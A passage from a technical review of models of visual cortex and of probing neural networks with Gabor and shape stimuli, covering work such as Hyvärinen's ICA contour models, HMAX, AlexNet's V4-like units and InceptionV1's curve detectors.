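Solving for the features gives $s_{\text{long}}=x_{\text{end}}$ and $s_{\text{short}}=x_{\text{mid}}-x_{\text{end}}$. The basis-vector map of the short feature has one bright ellipse in the middle and nothing at the end, yet a probe at the end lowers the feature's value. The map of the long feature has two bright ellipses, but only a probe at the end changes its value. With hundreds of inputs the differences are usually less extreme, but they have the same cause. If the features are independent with unit variance, $a_{ki}$ is the covariance between complex cell $k$ and feature $i$ over the training images. The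 older basis-vector maps therefore show which complex cells tend to be active with a feature, while Gabor maps show which stimuli drive it.

### Contours within one frequency band

Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2002), in *A multi-layer sparse coding network learns contour coding from natural images*, looked for a sparse description of complex-cell outputs. All their complex cells had the same preferred frequency, which kept the computation manageable. They also required the features and their coefficients to be non-negative, so a feature could only add to a complex cell's activity. The learned features represented contours, and the units had end-stopped receptive fields.

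The two-cell example shows how end-stopping can arise even in a model without negative coefficients. A long line activates both complex cells equally, and the long feature alone accounts for this activity, so the short feature stays at zero even though its preferred complex cell is active. In Gutmann and Hyvärinen's 2012 model, by contrast, the icons showed end-stopping as suppressed second-layer units.

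The 2002 model used only one frequency band, so it couldn't show whether contours in photographs link coarse and fine structure. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer studied this question in 2005.

### The 2005 experiments

Hyvärinen and colleagues took 50,000 patches of 24 by 24 pixels from photographs of wildlife scenes, subtracted each patch's mean and rescaled it to unit variance. They placed model complex cells on a 6 by 6 grid, with four orientations and three frequencies at every grid point:

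$$6\times6\times4\times3=432.$$

Each filter had a frequency bandwidth of 1.5 octaves and an orientation bandwidth of 37°. The complex-cell outputs were rescaled to have equal variance on photographs, so that no frequency band would dominate the analysis just because its outputs were larger.

The first experiment used only the middle band, which has 144 complex cells, and replaced non-negative sparse coding with ordinary ICA. The features were again short or long rows of complex cells lined up end to end. Ordinary ICA allows coefficients of either sign, but within a feature, the coefficients that clearly differed from zero almost always had the same sign. The non-negativity constraint used in 2002 had therefore made little difference. The ICA algorithm was also faster, which made it practical to include all three bands.

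The lengths of the contours were less robust. ICA algorithms use a nonlinear function to measure how far an output's distribution is from a bell curve, and some functions produced more long contours than others. A measure based on skewness seems to have produced the most. The typical length of a learned contour therefore depends on the modeller's choice of function as well as on the photographs.

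In the second experiment, ICA produced 432 features from the 432 complex cells. Many of these features pooled complex cells with different preferred frequencies but similar locations and orientations. Hyvärinen and colleagues measured this pooling with an index that is high when a feature has large coefficients at the same locations and orientations in more than one frequency band.

Some pooling could come from the filter bank itself, because neighbouring filters overlap in space and frequency. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on patches of white noise, in which the pixels are independent of one another. They set a threshold that only 1% of the features learned from noise exceeded. Of the features learned from photographs, 59% exceeded it, or about 255 features, where chance would give about four. With a looser threshold that 5% of the noise features exceeded, the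 share was 63%, so the result hardly depends on the choice of threshold.

They also checked whether the features kept the same orientation across frequencies. For each feature, they found the grid point where the coefficients had the largest sum, and the preferred orientation at that point. A feature passed if, in every frequency band, its largest coefficient belonged to the complex cell at that point with that orientation. For photographs, 86% of the features passed, compared with 34% for white noise. The test covers only the strongest point, so it shows that coarse and fine structure agree at the feature's centre, but a contour that bends away from there could still pass.

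### Why an edge needs several frequencies

Hyvärinen and colleagues think the features pool frequencies because photographs contain many sharp edges, which combine coarse and fine stripes. A single Gabor filter represents such an edge poorly because its light and dark stripes have fainter stripes beside them, called side-lobes, which the edge lacks.

Adding filters of other frequencies at the same place reduces the side-lobes. In the cross-section of an odd Gabor filter with a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves, the strongest side-lobe is about 24% as high as the main peak. Adding two filters of the same shape and height, one with half the frequency and one with double, reduces the strongest side-lobe to about 11% of the peak. The peak also moves closer to the light-dark border, from 0.22 to 0.15 of the middle filter's cycle, so the transition is steeper.

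Hyvärinen and colleagues did the same with learned coefficients. They rebuilt an image from one of the features, and the image's cross-section showed a sharp, local edge without side-lobes. Features learned from white noise gave either side-lobes or no sharp edge.

Complex cells discard phase, so the researchers had to choose one to build the image. They assumed that only the odd filters were active. With even filters, the same coefficients would have produced a narrow line. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence that the features represent something sharp with a broad range of frequencies, but it doesn't establish whether that is an edge or a line. Assuming an edge is reasonable for photographs of wildlife.

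Hyvärinen and colleagues predicted from this result that V2, or an area near it, should contain neurons that respond best to a sharp edge that has no side-lobes and is longer than the stimuli V1 neurons usually prefer. The closest recordings at the time suggested a different kind of neuron. Mareschal and Baker had found neurons in area 18 of cats, roughly comparable to V2, that respond to gratings whose contrast varies from place to place. Their model of these neurons pools complex cells within one frequency band and shows no preference for inputs lined up along a contour. Hyvärinen and colleagues suspected that physiologists had not looked much for neurons that combine frequencies because they were used to thinking of vision in separate frequency channels.

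### What white noise leaves uncontrolled

White noise is a useful control for the geometry of the filter bank, but besides lacking edges, it contains equally strong stripes at every frequency, whereas in photographs the amplitude of stripes falls roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency. A Gabor filter with a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves passes stripes of half its preferred frequency at 47% of its peak sensitivity. In photographs, these coarser stripes are about twice as strong as those at the preferred frequency, so they contribute almost as much to the output.

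Filters in neighbouring bands therefore share more of their input when they process photographs. For example, if two complex cells have the same position and orientation but preferred frequencies an octave apart, the correlation between their outputs is roughly 0.2 in white noise and 0.5 in noise with the frequency content of photographs. Neither kind of noise contains edges. Because the coefficients in a basis vector are covariances, some of this extra correlation would appear as pooling over frequency.

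A stricter control would keep each photograph's mixture of frequencies but randomise their phases. This destroys the edges, because an edge requires stripes of different widths to line up. Pooling above the level found with these images would be much better evidence for the step-edge explanation. The 59% may well overstate how much of the pooling comes from edges, but we can't tell by how much without this control.

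The 2018 network largely avoids the problem because the noise in its training had almost the same frequency content as the photographs. Unit 4 in its fourth layer combines several frequencies at one orientation. This is only one example, but it supports the 2005 finding with a different training objective and without a fixed filter bank.

### Comparisons with V2

In 2015, Hosoya and Hyvärinen returned to simulated complex cells in *A Hierarchical Statistical Model of Natural Images Explains Tuning Properties in V2*. They used a variant of ICA that learns more features than it has input dimensions, then classified the resulting units into types, including one related to corners. In his notes on the paper, Hyvärinen describes its agreement with physiological measurements as excellent.

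A step before the ICA strongly affected this agreement. Hosoya and Hyvärinen reported a year later that they had needed to discard most of the principal components of the complex-cell outputs, because otherwise the units' receptive fields were too small to compare with those of V2 neurons. Dropping the fine components made each input cover a wider area, as in their later work on pooling. The size of the receptive fields therefore can't count as a prediction from photographs alone. The types of unit are more convincing as predictions, since reducing the dimensions doesn't specify which orientations a unit will combine.

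Physiologists have mapped orientation preferences in different parts of a V2 neuron's receptive field, much as Gabor probing does for a model unit. Anzai, Peng and Van Essen published such measurements in 2007. An earlier conference abstract, *Receptive field structure of monkey V2 neurons for encoding orientation contrast* (2002), reports that 21 of 42 neurons had orientation tuning that differed significantly across the receptive field. In many of these neurons, different subregions preferred orientations nearly at right angles to each other. The abstract suggests these neurons could help encode corners, angles, curves and the borders between textures.

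With 42 neurons, the true share could plausibly be between about a third and two thirds. Even if it were a third, long, straight contours, the main finding of the 2002 and 2005 models, would describe only part of V2. Preferences at right angles fit a corner detector such as unit 19 of the 2018 network better than a gently bent contour, whose orientation changes little between neighbouring places.

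In *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024) traced the inputs of V2 directly by injecting tracers at ten places in the V2 of four macaques. The tracers travelled back along nerve fibres and labelled between 162 and 7,402 V1 neurons per injection. Hassanpour and colleagues had already imaged the orientation preferences across V1, so they could draw each labelled neuron as a short line showing its preferred orientation at its place in the visual field. The resulting maps are a biological counterpart of the 2005 maps.

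On average, 48% of the labelled neurons preferred an orientation within 22.5° of the preference at the V2 site, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. The share ranged from 35% to 73% across injections. A contour unit needs connections between similar orientations, but many inputs had quite different preferences, some at right angles to that of the V2 site. When Hassanpour and colleagues added up Gabor models of the V1 neurons, some sites gave longer versions of a V1 receptive field and others complicated patterns with several oriented parts.

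The paper criticises earlier models of V2 for assumptions that nobody had tested against anatomy, such as sparse coding or a fixed number of V1 inputs per neuron. Its own model also sets some things by hand. Every V1 neuron in the model has the same preferred frequency, one cycle per degree, because that was the frequency of the gratings in the imaging experiment, so the model can't test whether V2 pools frequencies. The weights come from the similarity between the tuning curves in V1 and V2, so it is less surprising that the model predicts V2's orientation tuning. Explaining texture responses is a harder test, because the weights were not based on textures.

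Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues included scale as well as orientation. They recorded from V2 in two macaques while showing several superimposed grating patches, each with its own place, orientation and scale, and modelled each neuron as a sparse combination of fixed V1-like outputs. Because the front end is fixed, every fitted weight refers to a known place, orientation and scale, which makes the real neurons easier to interpret. Showing several patches together also lets interactions between them affect the fit, such as the suppression by nearby edges at right angles that Rowekamp and Sharpee (2017) found with natural images in *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*.

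### HMAX

HMAX, a model of object recognition in the cortex by Riesenhuber and Poggio, fixes the pooling as well as the filters. Serre and Riesenhuber (2004), in *Realistic Modeling of Simple and Complex Cell Tuning in the HMAX Model*, describe the standard version in detail:

1. Filters with four orientations and 12 sizes, from 7 to 29 pixels across, cover an image of 160 by 160 pixels.
2. Each complex unit takes the largest response among filters of one orientation, over a set range of neighbouring positions and sizes.
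3. Each unit in the next stage combines four adjacent complex units arranged in a square. Each of the four can have any of four orientations, which gives $4^4=256$ types, and the model includes all of them.
4. For each type, an output unit takes the largest response over all positions and sizes.
5. Units tuned to particular views of objects read these 256 outputs.

Learning happens only in the last step, where a unit stores the outputs that a training picture produces. Serre and Riesenhuber call the third stage's settings somewhat arbitrary, because physiologists had not measured neurons at that level precisely enough to determine what the settings should be.

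Since we know the wiring of every third-stage unit, HMAX can show how much a map made by probing reveals. Kouh and Riesenhuber (2003), in *Investigating Shape Representation in Area V4 with HMAX*, ran a similar test. They presented long bars at intervals of 10°, with nine widths and at many positions. For each unit, they found the preferred width, took the largest response over all positions at each orientation, and subtracted the response to a blank. They then drew one polar plot per unit, with the angle showing orientation and the distance showing the response. Some of their eight groups of units illustrate the results:

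| Orientations of the four inputs | Number of types | Polar plot |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | One sharp peak |
| Two of one, two at right angles | 12 | Two sharp peaks |
| Two of one, two at 45° to them | 24 | One broad peak |
| All different | 24 | Nearly flat |

In a single plot, the 24 types in the last row, which have four different orientations, all appear to have hardly any orientation preference, although each detects a specific arrangement. A separate plot for each quarter of the receptive field would distinguish them, which is a good argument for spreading the plots over the image as Gutmann and Hyvärinen did.

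Local probes would still understate the response to the whole arrangement. A third-stage unit has four inputs $c_1,\dots,c_4$ between 0 and 1, and its output is greatest when all four are 1:

$$r=\exp\!\Big[-\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{4}(1-c_k)^2\Big]$$

The unit's response is 0.14 to a blank, 0.22 when one input is fully active, and 1 when all four are. With the blank response subtracted, a single active input produces 0.09. Four such responses add up to 0.35, but the complete pattern produces 0.86. A local map would correctly show which orientation the unit prefers in each quarter, but the sum of its parts would be less than half the response to the complete pattern.

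The choice of filters also matters. Kouh and Riesenhuber report that the original filters of HMAX had an orientation bandwidth of about 90°, far wider than that of typical V1 neurons. They replaced these with Gabor filters whose median bandwidth was 39°, close to the 42° in V1. The third-stage units then had a median of 77°, close to the 75° in V4, a later visual area. They chose this example from several settings because it fit reasonably well, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 11% of the third-stage units had a bandwidth above 90°, compared with 33% of V4 neurons, a shortfall they attribute to first-stage filters that were too uniform. The increase in bandwidth from the first stage to the third is more reliable, because it appeared over a wide range of settings and follows from combining inputs with different orientations.

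Serre and Riesenhuber found that the filter formula could change how closely orientation tuning curves measured with bars, edges and gratings agree. The three curves were similar with Gabor filters, but with the original filters, based on derivatives of a Gaussian, the curve for bars differed from the other two.

Modellers still build front ends by hand, sometimes including the contour stage. Beuth and Kowerko (2026), in *On the Transfer of Collinearity to Computer Vision*, place a layer of fixed links on top of a Gabor bank. Each link strengthens the response to an edge if other edges of the same orientation lie on a straight line with it. They took the range of the links, 5 to 14 cycles of the Gabor filter, from experiments on human perception. The layer reduced the error rate from 6.5% to 5.26% in finding faults on semiconductor wafers, and from 21.65% to 6.64% in recognising defects in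 nanomaterials. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it brought little or no benefit. Beuth and Kowerko conclude that the links suit man-made structures, which often consist of lines. These results don't show that training on natural images would produce the same links.

### Which findings depend on the filter bank

The models differ in how much the modeller decides in advance:

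| Model | Fixed | Learned | Source of the maps | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer and Hyvärinen, 2002 | Complex cells in one frequency band | Non-negative sparse features | Coefficients on labelled inputs | Ordinary ICA gave similar contours in 2005 |
| Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2005 | 432 complex cells in three bands | 432 ICA features | Coefficients on labelled inputs | White noise through the same bank |
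| Hosoya and Hyvärinen, 2015 | Complex cells and strength of dimension reduction | More features than input dimensions | Coefficients on labelled inputs | Comparison with V2 measurements |
| HMAX | Filters, pooling and 256 combinations | View-tuned units | Known wiring, or polar plots from bars | Comparison with V1 and V4 measurements |
| Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018 | Layer sizes, squaring and gain control | Weights of all four layers | Gabor probes | Photographs that strongly activate the units |

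Contours are the most secure finding. They appeared with non-negative sparse coding, with ordinary ICA and with Ceylan and Gutmann's training method, which used no fixed filters. In the 2005 control, white noise produced only weak traces of them. But all these models square the first filters' outputs or otherwise discard their sign before looking for contours, so the comparison doesn't show whether contours would still appear without that step.

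Pooling over frequency also appears in both models, but at different stages. In the 2005 model it appears directly above the complex cells. In the 2018 network, unit 4 combines frequencies in the fourth layer, after the third has learned contours. The 2005 model had only one trainable layer, so any frequency pooling had to appear there, and its result doesn't settle whether frequencies are best combined before or after the contours form. Its fixed bank also makes this kind of pooling easier to find, because complex cells of all three frequencies share exactly the same 36 centres, while learned filters don't come in such matching sets.

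The filter bank could be a bigger reason why straight contours predominate in the older models. Its four orientations are 45° apart, so a feature can represent a slight bend only by mixing coefficients. The bank also covers the angles between them unevenly. If the orientation bandwidth of 37° is the full width at half the peak output, a long grating halfway between two orientations gives each of the two filters about 36% of its peak output, or 13% after squaring. Gently curving contours produce weaker and less consistent activity than straight ones at the four chosen angles, which makes them harder to learn. The 2018 network could learn filters at any angle, and its third layer contains both bent and straight contours.

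The 2018 network's maps also come from probing rather than from basis vectors, which could account for part of the difference. To separate the two explanations, one could train a third layer like that network's on the 432 fixed complex cells, then map its units both from their weights and with Gabor probes. The filter bank would be the likely cause if the bends appeared only with learned filters, and the mapping method would be the likely cause if they appeared in the probed maps of both models but not in the maps drawn from weights.

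## Probing convolutional networks with Gabors and other simple shapes

The network that Ceylan and Gutmann probed takes small grey patches, squares its first-layer outputs and has a separate weight for every connection. Most trained image networks are convolutional and take colour photographs. We can still show them Gabor stimuli and record every unit's output, but we have to position and prepare the stimuli differently and find another way to determine the pooling.

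### One map per channel

A convolutional layer applies each of its small sets of weights, called kernels, at positions all over its input. A kernel's outputs form a channel, with one unit per position. Because these units share the same weights, mapping one of them is enough for the whole channel. AlexNet, a convolutional network that made large gains in object recognition in 2012, has more than 1.5 million units, but Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) had to examine only 22,096 of them in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They took the central unit of each channel, plus every unit in the last three layers, which are fully connected and share no weights.

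We therefore measure probe positions from the centre of the chosen unit's receptive field. The width of that field follows from the kernels and their strides, where the stride is the number of steps a kernel moves between stops. Let $w$ be the width in image pixels and $J$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring units, both starting at 1. A stage with kernel size $k$ and stride $s$ changes them to

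$$w'=w+(k-1)J,\qquad J'=sJ.$$

AlexNet's first kernels are 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, and pooling stages with $k=3$ and $s=2$ follow the first and second convolutional layers. The formula gives:

| Layer | Width of receptive field | Distance between neighbouring units |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 11 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Conv2 | 51 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Conv3 | 99 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Conv4 | 131 pixels | 16 pixels |
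| Conv5 | 163 pixels | 16 pixels |

Moving the image by 16 pixels shifts the Conv5 responses by exactly one unit, but moving it by 5 pixels changes their values, because the lower layers then sample the image at different points. Pospisil and colleagues saw a sign of this effect in Conv4, where the similarity between a unit's responses at two positions rose and fell every 8 pixels. Probes spaced 16 pixels apart would test only one alignment with the sampling grid, whereas probes spaced 6 pixels apart would test eight.

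Shared weights also save a lot of computation. When a probe moves 16 pixels to the right, a Conv5 unit responds as its left-hand neighbour did before the move. A single pass therefore gives responses for a grid of probe positions, as long as the units we read are clear of the image border. AlexNet's usual input of 227 pixels is too small for this, but convolutional layers accept images of any size, and 323 pixels is enough for an 11 by 11 grid across the Conv5 receptive field. With 12 orientations, 4 frequencies and 8 phases, mapping all of Conv5 takes 384 passes instead of 46,464. Three more sets of passes, with the probe moved 8 pixels across, down and both, would halve the grid spacing.

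The border matters because kernels there reach past the edge of the image, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. This padding can act like an edge that isn't in the picture. At AlexNet's usual input size, only the middle 5 by 5 of the 13 by 13 units in a Conv5 channel have receptive fields that fit inside the image. In many later networks, deep units have receptive fields wider than the image, so even the central unit's map depends somewhat on the padding.

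### Colour, brightness and negative responses

A grey Gabor stimulus has the same values in its red, green and blue channels, so a unit that adds red and subtracts green in equal amounts outputs zero for every grey stimulus, and its map would be empty. Finding such units requires coloured stimuli. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, made red–green and yellow–violet Gabor patches by choosing a direction in a colour space based on human vision. They converted the colours to red, green and blue values and checked that a screen could display them.

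The probes also need to be scaled in the same way as the network's training images. A common method for photographs scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtracts each colour channel's average (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Mid-grey then becomes 0.07 in red, 0.20 in green and 0.42 in blue. This is slightly bluer than the average photograph and makes a faint edge against the zero padding. A background in the average colour avoids that edge, at least in the first layer.

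Most convolutional networks have no gain control at the input, so a probe's contrast affects the response. AlexNet is a partial exception because it has normalisation layers, and Pospisil and colleagues found that dimming their shapes from the maximum of 255 to 100 made little difference. Experimenters using other networks should vary the contrast or at least report it. One advantage of having no gain control is that a blank image can again serve as a baseline.

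After each weighted sum, most convolutional networks set negative values to zero, a step called rectification. Suppose a unit's sum is −1 for a blank image, −0.2 for a vertical probe and −2 for a horizontal one. All three become zero, so a map drawn from the final outputs would show no preference. This could realistically happen in deeper units, which may need several pieces of a pattern before their sum becomes positive. Reading the unit before rectification and subtracting the blank's value gives 0.8 for vertical and −1 for horizontal. But later layers receive only the rectified values, so a preference that appears only in negative sums has no effect on them.

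Unlike squaring, rectification also lets a unit respond differently to a light stripe on dark and a dark stripe on light, so the phases have to cover the full 360° rather than 180° as in the 2018 network. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* describes a simple procedure for first-layer units, in which the experimenters showed gratings at eight angles, tried various phases for each, and kept the phase with the largest response.

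### Pooling without pooling weights

AlexNet's pooling stages have no equivalent of the bars that show pooling strength in the 2018 network. A max-pooling unit takes the largest value among 3 by 3 neighbours in one channel, and training doesn't change this rule. Pooling gives the unit some tolerance to phase, but how much depends on the stripes. The Conv1 neighbours are 4 pixels apart. If the stripes have a cycle of 12 pixels, the three units in a row receive phases 120° apart, and the largest output never falls below half its peak. If the cycle is 8 pixels, the neighbours are half a cycle apart, and all three outputs can be zero at once.

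We can look for learned pooling in the weights of the next layer. A Conv2 unit in AlexNet has 5 by 5 weights for each of 48 Conv1 channels, or 1,200 weights. Since most Conv1 kernels have a recognisable orientation and frequency, we can draw the Conv2 unit directly from its weights, much as Hyvärinen's group drew units above a fixed bank of complex cells. The weights are signed, so each channel needs separate bars for positive and negative weights to avoid mixing support with suppression. We also need to scale each bar by how strongly its channel usually responds.

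Phase tolerance can arise from such weights without being designed in. A unit that adds the rectified outputs of filters with the same orientation but different phases responds much like a complex cell. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lists "complex Gabor" detectors of this kind among the early units of another image classifier.

The alternative is to measure the tolerance. Pospisil and colleagues showed each unit the same set of stimuli at many positions and asked whether the order of preference stayed the same. Let $\mathbf p_i$ be the list of responses at position $i$. Their measure of translation invariance is

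$$TI=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf p_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{SD}(\mathbf p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(\mathbf p_j)}.$$

$TI$ equals 1 if moving the stimuli only scales the responses up or down, and 0 if the preferences at different positions are unrelated. It gives little weight to positions where the unit barely responds. For example, the responses at two positions might have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, while those at a third position, at the edge, have a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation with the others. The average correlation is then only 0.3, but $TI$ is $0.9/1.2=0.75$, which describes the unit better.

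### Curved shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to classify photographs contains units like the neurons of V4. Many V4 neurons respond most strongly to shapes with a certain curvature at a certain place on the outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor measured these responses in 2001 with 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations, 362 stimuli in all. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the same stimuli, drawn in white on black, with the largest shape 32 pixels across.

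They then fitted each unit with a model that the V4 researchers had used. It describes every piece $j$ of the outline of shape $i$ by its curvature $c_{ij}$, from −1 for a sharp dent to 1 for a sharp point, and by its angle $a_{ij}$ around the centre of the shape. The predicted response depends only on the piece that the unit likes best:

$$R_i=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

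The preferred curvature is $\mu_c$, the preferred angle is $\mu_a$, and the two $\sigma$ values describe how selective the unit is. Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the combination whose predictions had the highest correlation $r$ with the unit's responses. They excluded units that responded to so few shapes, or so evenly across shapes, that no V4 neuron in the data resembled them. Across the network, 13% of units had an output of zero for every shape.

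The study compares whole distributions of $r$ and sets no threshold for a unit to pass. The median $r$ was 0.48 for 109 V4 neurons and somewhat higher for Conv2 and every layer above it, so at least half of the fitted units in each of those layers had a higher $r$ than the median neuron. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had an $r$ above 0.5, and none reached the values of the best units in the trained network or the best neurons. The comparison with V4 slightly favors the network because neurons are noisy and units are not. After a correction for noise, V4's median was higher than that of any layer.

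A good fit to centred shapes was easier to find than tolerance to position. Unit 113 in Conv2 fitted the curvature model with an $r$ of 0.78. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. Only Conv5 and the three layers above it had a median $TI$ close to or above that of V4. Training mattered even more for position tolerance than for curvature. Very few units in the untrained fully connected layers reached the median $TI$ of their trained counterparts, so convolution and max pooling don't provide this tolerance by themselves.

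Pospisil and colleagues also looked at the photographs that drove the best-fitting units most strongly. In the fitted model, Unit 113 in Conv2 is a detector of a sharp point at the upper left, but in photographs it responded to lines of one orientation, including lines in textures. It had responded to the pointed shapes because their long sides had that orientation. In Conv3 to Conv5, the photographs more often matched the fitted curvature. One Conv3 unit responded most strongly to the rounded lower border of light objects, often dogs' paws, and a Conv5 unit responded most strongly to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples.

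The shapes drove units in the last layers poorly. From the first fully connected layer onwards, the range of responses to shapes was a half to a third of the range for photographs. Among the ten most V4-like units of each layer, the response to the best photograph was about 2 times the response to the best shape in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 times in the first two fully connected layers, and more than 8 times in the last. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that these units respond to a combination of outline, texture, colour and background that usually goes with a category, and that a plain white shape supplies only the outline. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the weak shape preferences of two output units. The unit for ping-pong balls preferred rounded shapes, and the unit for red wolves preferred a dent between two points.

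### Curves in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a much smaller group of units in much more detail. Layer 3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is only a few convolutional layers from the image and contains 10 units that seem to detect curves. Each unit prefers a different orientation. Photographs don't come labelled with the radius and orientation of their curves, so the researchers drew artificial curves and varied both.

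Some of these simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average response to photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, but responded less as the curve turned away from the preferred orientation. They also responded weakly to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, so they might detect anything with the right orientation, whether curved or straight. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the strongest response rose with each step.

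Cammarata and colleagues used a radial tuning curve to show a whole family of units at once. It resembles one of the polar plots in a space-orientation receptive field, with the response in standard deviations, but it doesn't show location. Its angles also cover a full 360°, because a curved stimulus, unlike a stripe pattern, looks different upside down.

The artificial curves could still have been a special case, so the researchers tested the units in several other ways, mostly using unit 379:

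- They used an optimisation procedure to create images that made a unit respond as strongly as possible. The images always contained curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety.
- They rotated photographs that strongly activated a unit. Its response fell as another unit's response rose, and together the units covered nearly all orientations.
- Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images without a curve. The strongest responses went with curves.
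- For individual photographs, they traced which inputs from the layer below had raised or lowered the response.

The follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (2021), describes curve units built by hand from the algorithm found in the network's weights. These artificial units responded to synthetic curves much as the learned ones did.

The hand-sorted photographs give the least clear result. Unit 379 responds to only about 11% of inputs, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses come from images without an obvious curve. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each response by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to subtle curves missed in the sorting and to misfires on noisy images. They found some missed curves when they traced the inputs, but they don't say how much of the remaining 45% these account for. The evidence that the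 unit detects curves is strong mainly because the different tests agree.

The experiments with drawn curves also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved the response by several standard deviations. A grid of probes with only a few widely spaced orientations could therefore easily measure a unit's response at an untypical point.

The radial tuning curves of layer 3b had two large gaps, where none of the 10 units responded much. Other units, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly explained these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) explains more of them using a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features responded to synthetic curves at orientations between those of the known units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026)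 lets a feature occupy several dimensions of a layer's activity. One such feature covered all the orientations that the individual units and the autoencoder's features had divided into narrow ranges. If that is the better description, a map of a single unit shows only part of a larger feature, however carefully we choose the probes.

### Orientation and frequency in current networks

Much of the recent work concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine information across all patches from the first layer on. This design does not confine a unit to a small part of the image. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether orientation tuning still arises. They ran 720 Gabor stimuli (36 orientations × 4 phases × 5 frequencies) through transformers from several families and recorded responses at nine depths.

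Orientation selectivity does arise, and the training method affected it more than network size did. In most model families, activity patterns reflected orientation differences best in the early or middle layers. The DINO networks, which learn from unlabelled images, continued to reflect these differences until about 60% of their depth, while AIMv2, which learns by predicting image and text piece by piece, had stopped doing so by 10%. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, the effect was still increasing at the last layer. The selective units typically had a half-width of 15° to 40°, a range that Mohan and colleagues regard as similar to that in V1.

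Their counts of selective units need some care. A unit counts as selective if its tuning is stronger than in 95% of random shuffles of the orientation labels. But a noise-free network responds almost identically to stripes 5° apart, so its tuning curves are smooth. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so a unit with one broad, shallow bump can pass easily. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is a better guide, and Mohan and colleagues did this for one large transformer. Training increased the number of selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in the deep ones.

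They also combined the responses to the four phases by taking their root mean square. This suits features that can't be negative, but ordinary units can be negative, and for them it makes suppression look like a preference. Plotting absolute values in a polar map causes the same error.

Convolutional networks tend to respond most strongly to fine stripes. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight architectures on sharp photographs alone or on mixtures of sharp and blurred ones, and tested them with gratings. The networks trained only on sharp images preferred the highest frequencies, and those trained with the most blur preferred the lowest. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* compares 40 networks with V1 and also finds an excess of units tuned to fine stripes. The closer a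 network's frequency preferences were to V1's, the better it predicted the responses of V1 neurons ($R=0.66$). A grid of frequencies taken from physiology could therefore miss those that many units in a standard network respond to.

### Networks fitted to recordings

Some researchers train a network to predict the activity of real neurons and then probe the network in place of the animal. This is useful only if the network's tuning matches the neurons', including for stimuli it never saw in training. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, tested this with a small convolutional model of cat neurons. They fitted the model to responses to photographs and used it to predict responses to gratings. For the 39 neurons with both kinds of data, the predictions explained an average of 58.2% of the variance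 in spatial frequency tuning. That is accurate enough to find many preferred frequencies, but a detailed map from such a model would contain considerable error.

A network can predict neurons well and still have the wrong internal tuning. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks with different visual stages on recordings from V1 in freely moving mice. Two of them predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the researchers decoded which of eight orientations a grating had from the visual stage, they were correct 78% of the time with one network and 61% with the other. Most of the networks had moderate orientation selectivity and preferred coarse stripes, at about 0.08 cycles per degree, as mouse neurons do. Networks that match the recordings about equally well can therefore differ in what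 their inner units detect, so a map of those units is a more reliable description of the model than of the mouse.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied V4 in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes*, using a network fitted to imaging data from three macaques. Each output predicts the average activity of a piece of cortex 90 micrometres across. They showed the network Pasupathy and Connor's shapes, flat textures and about 30,000 images of solid objects. They scaled the shapes and textures to each output's receptive field and centred them on it. Places that preferred outlined shapes to textures also tended to prefer solid objects to flat ones. With AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues had used one stimulus size for all layers, which makes layers easier to compare but means that a shape can fill a very different share of the receptive field depending on the layer.

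### The missing space-orientation maps

The studies differ in what they do with location:

| Study | Network | Stimuli | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | Vision transformers | Gabor stimuli | Averaged over patches |
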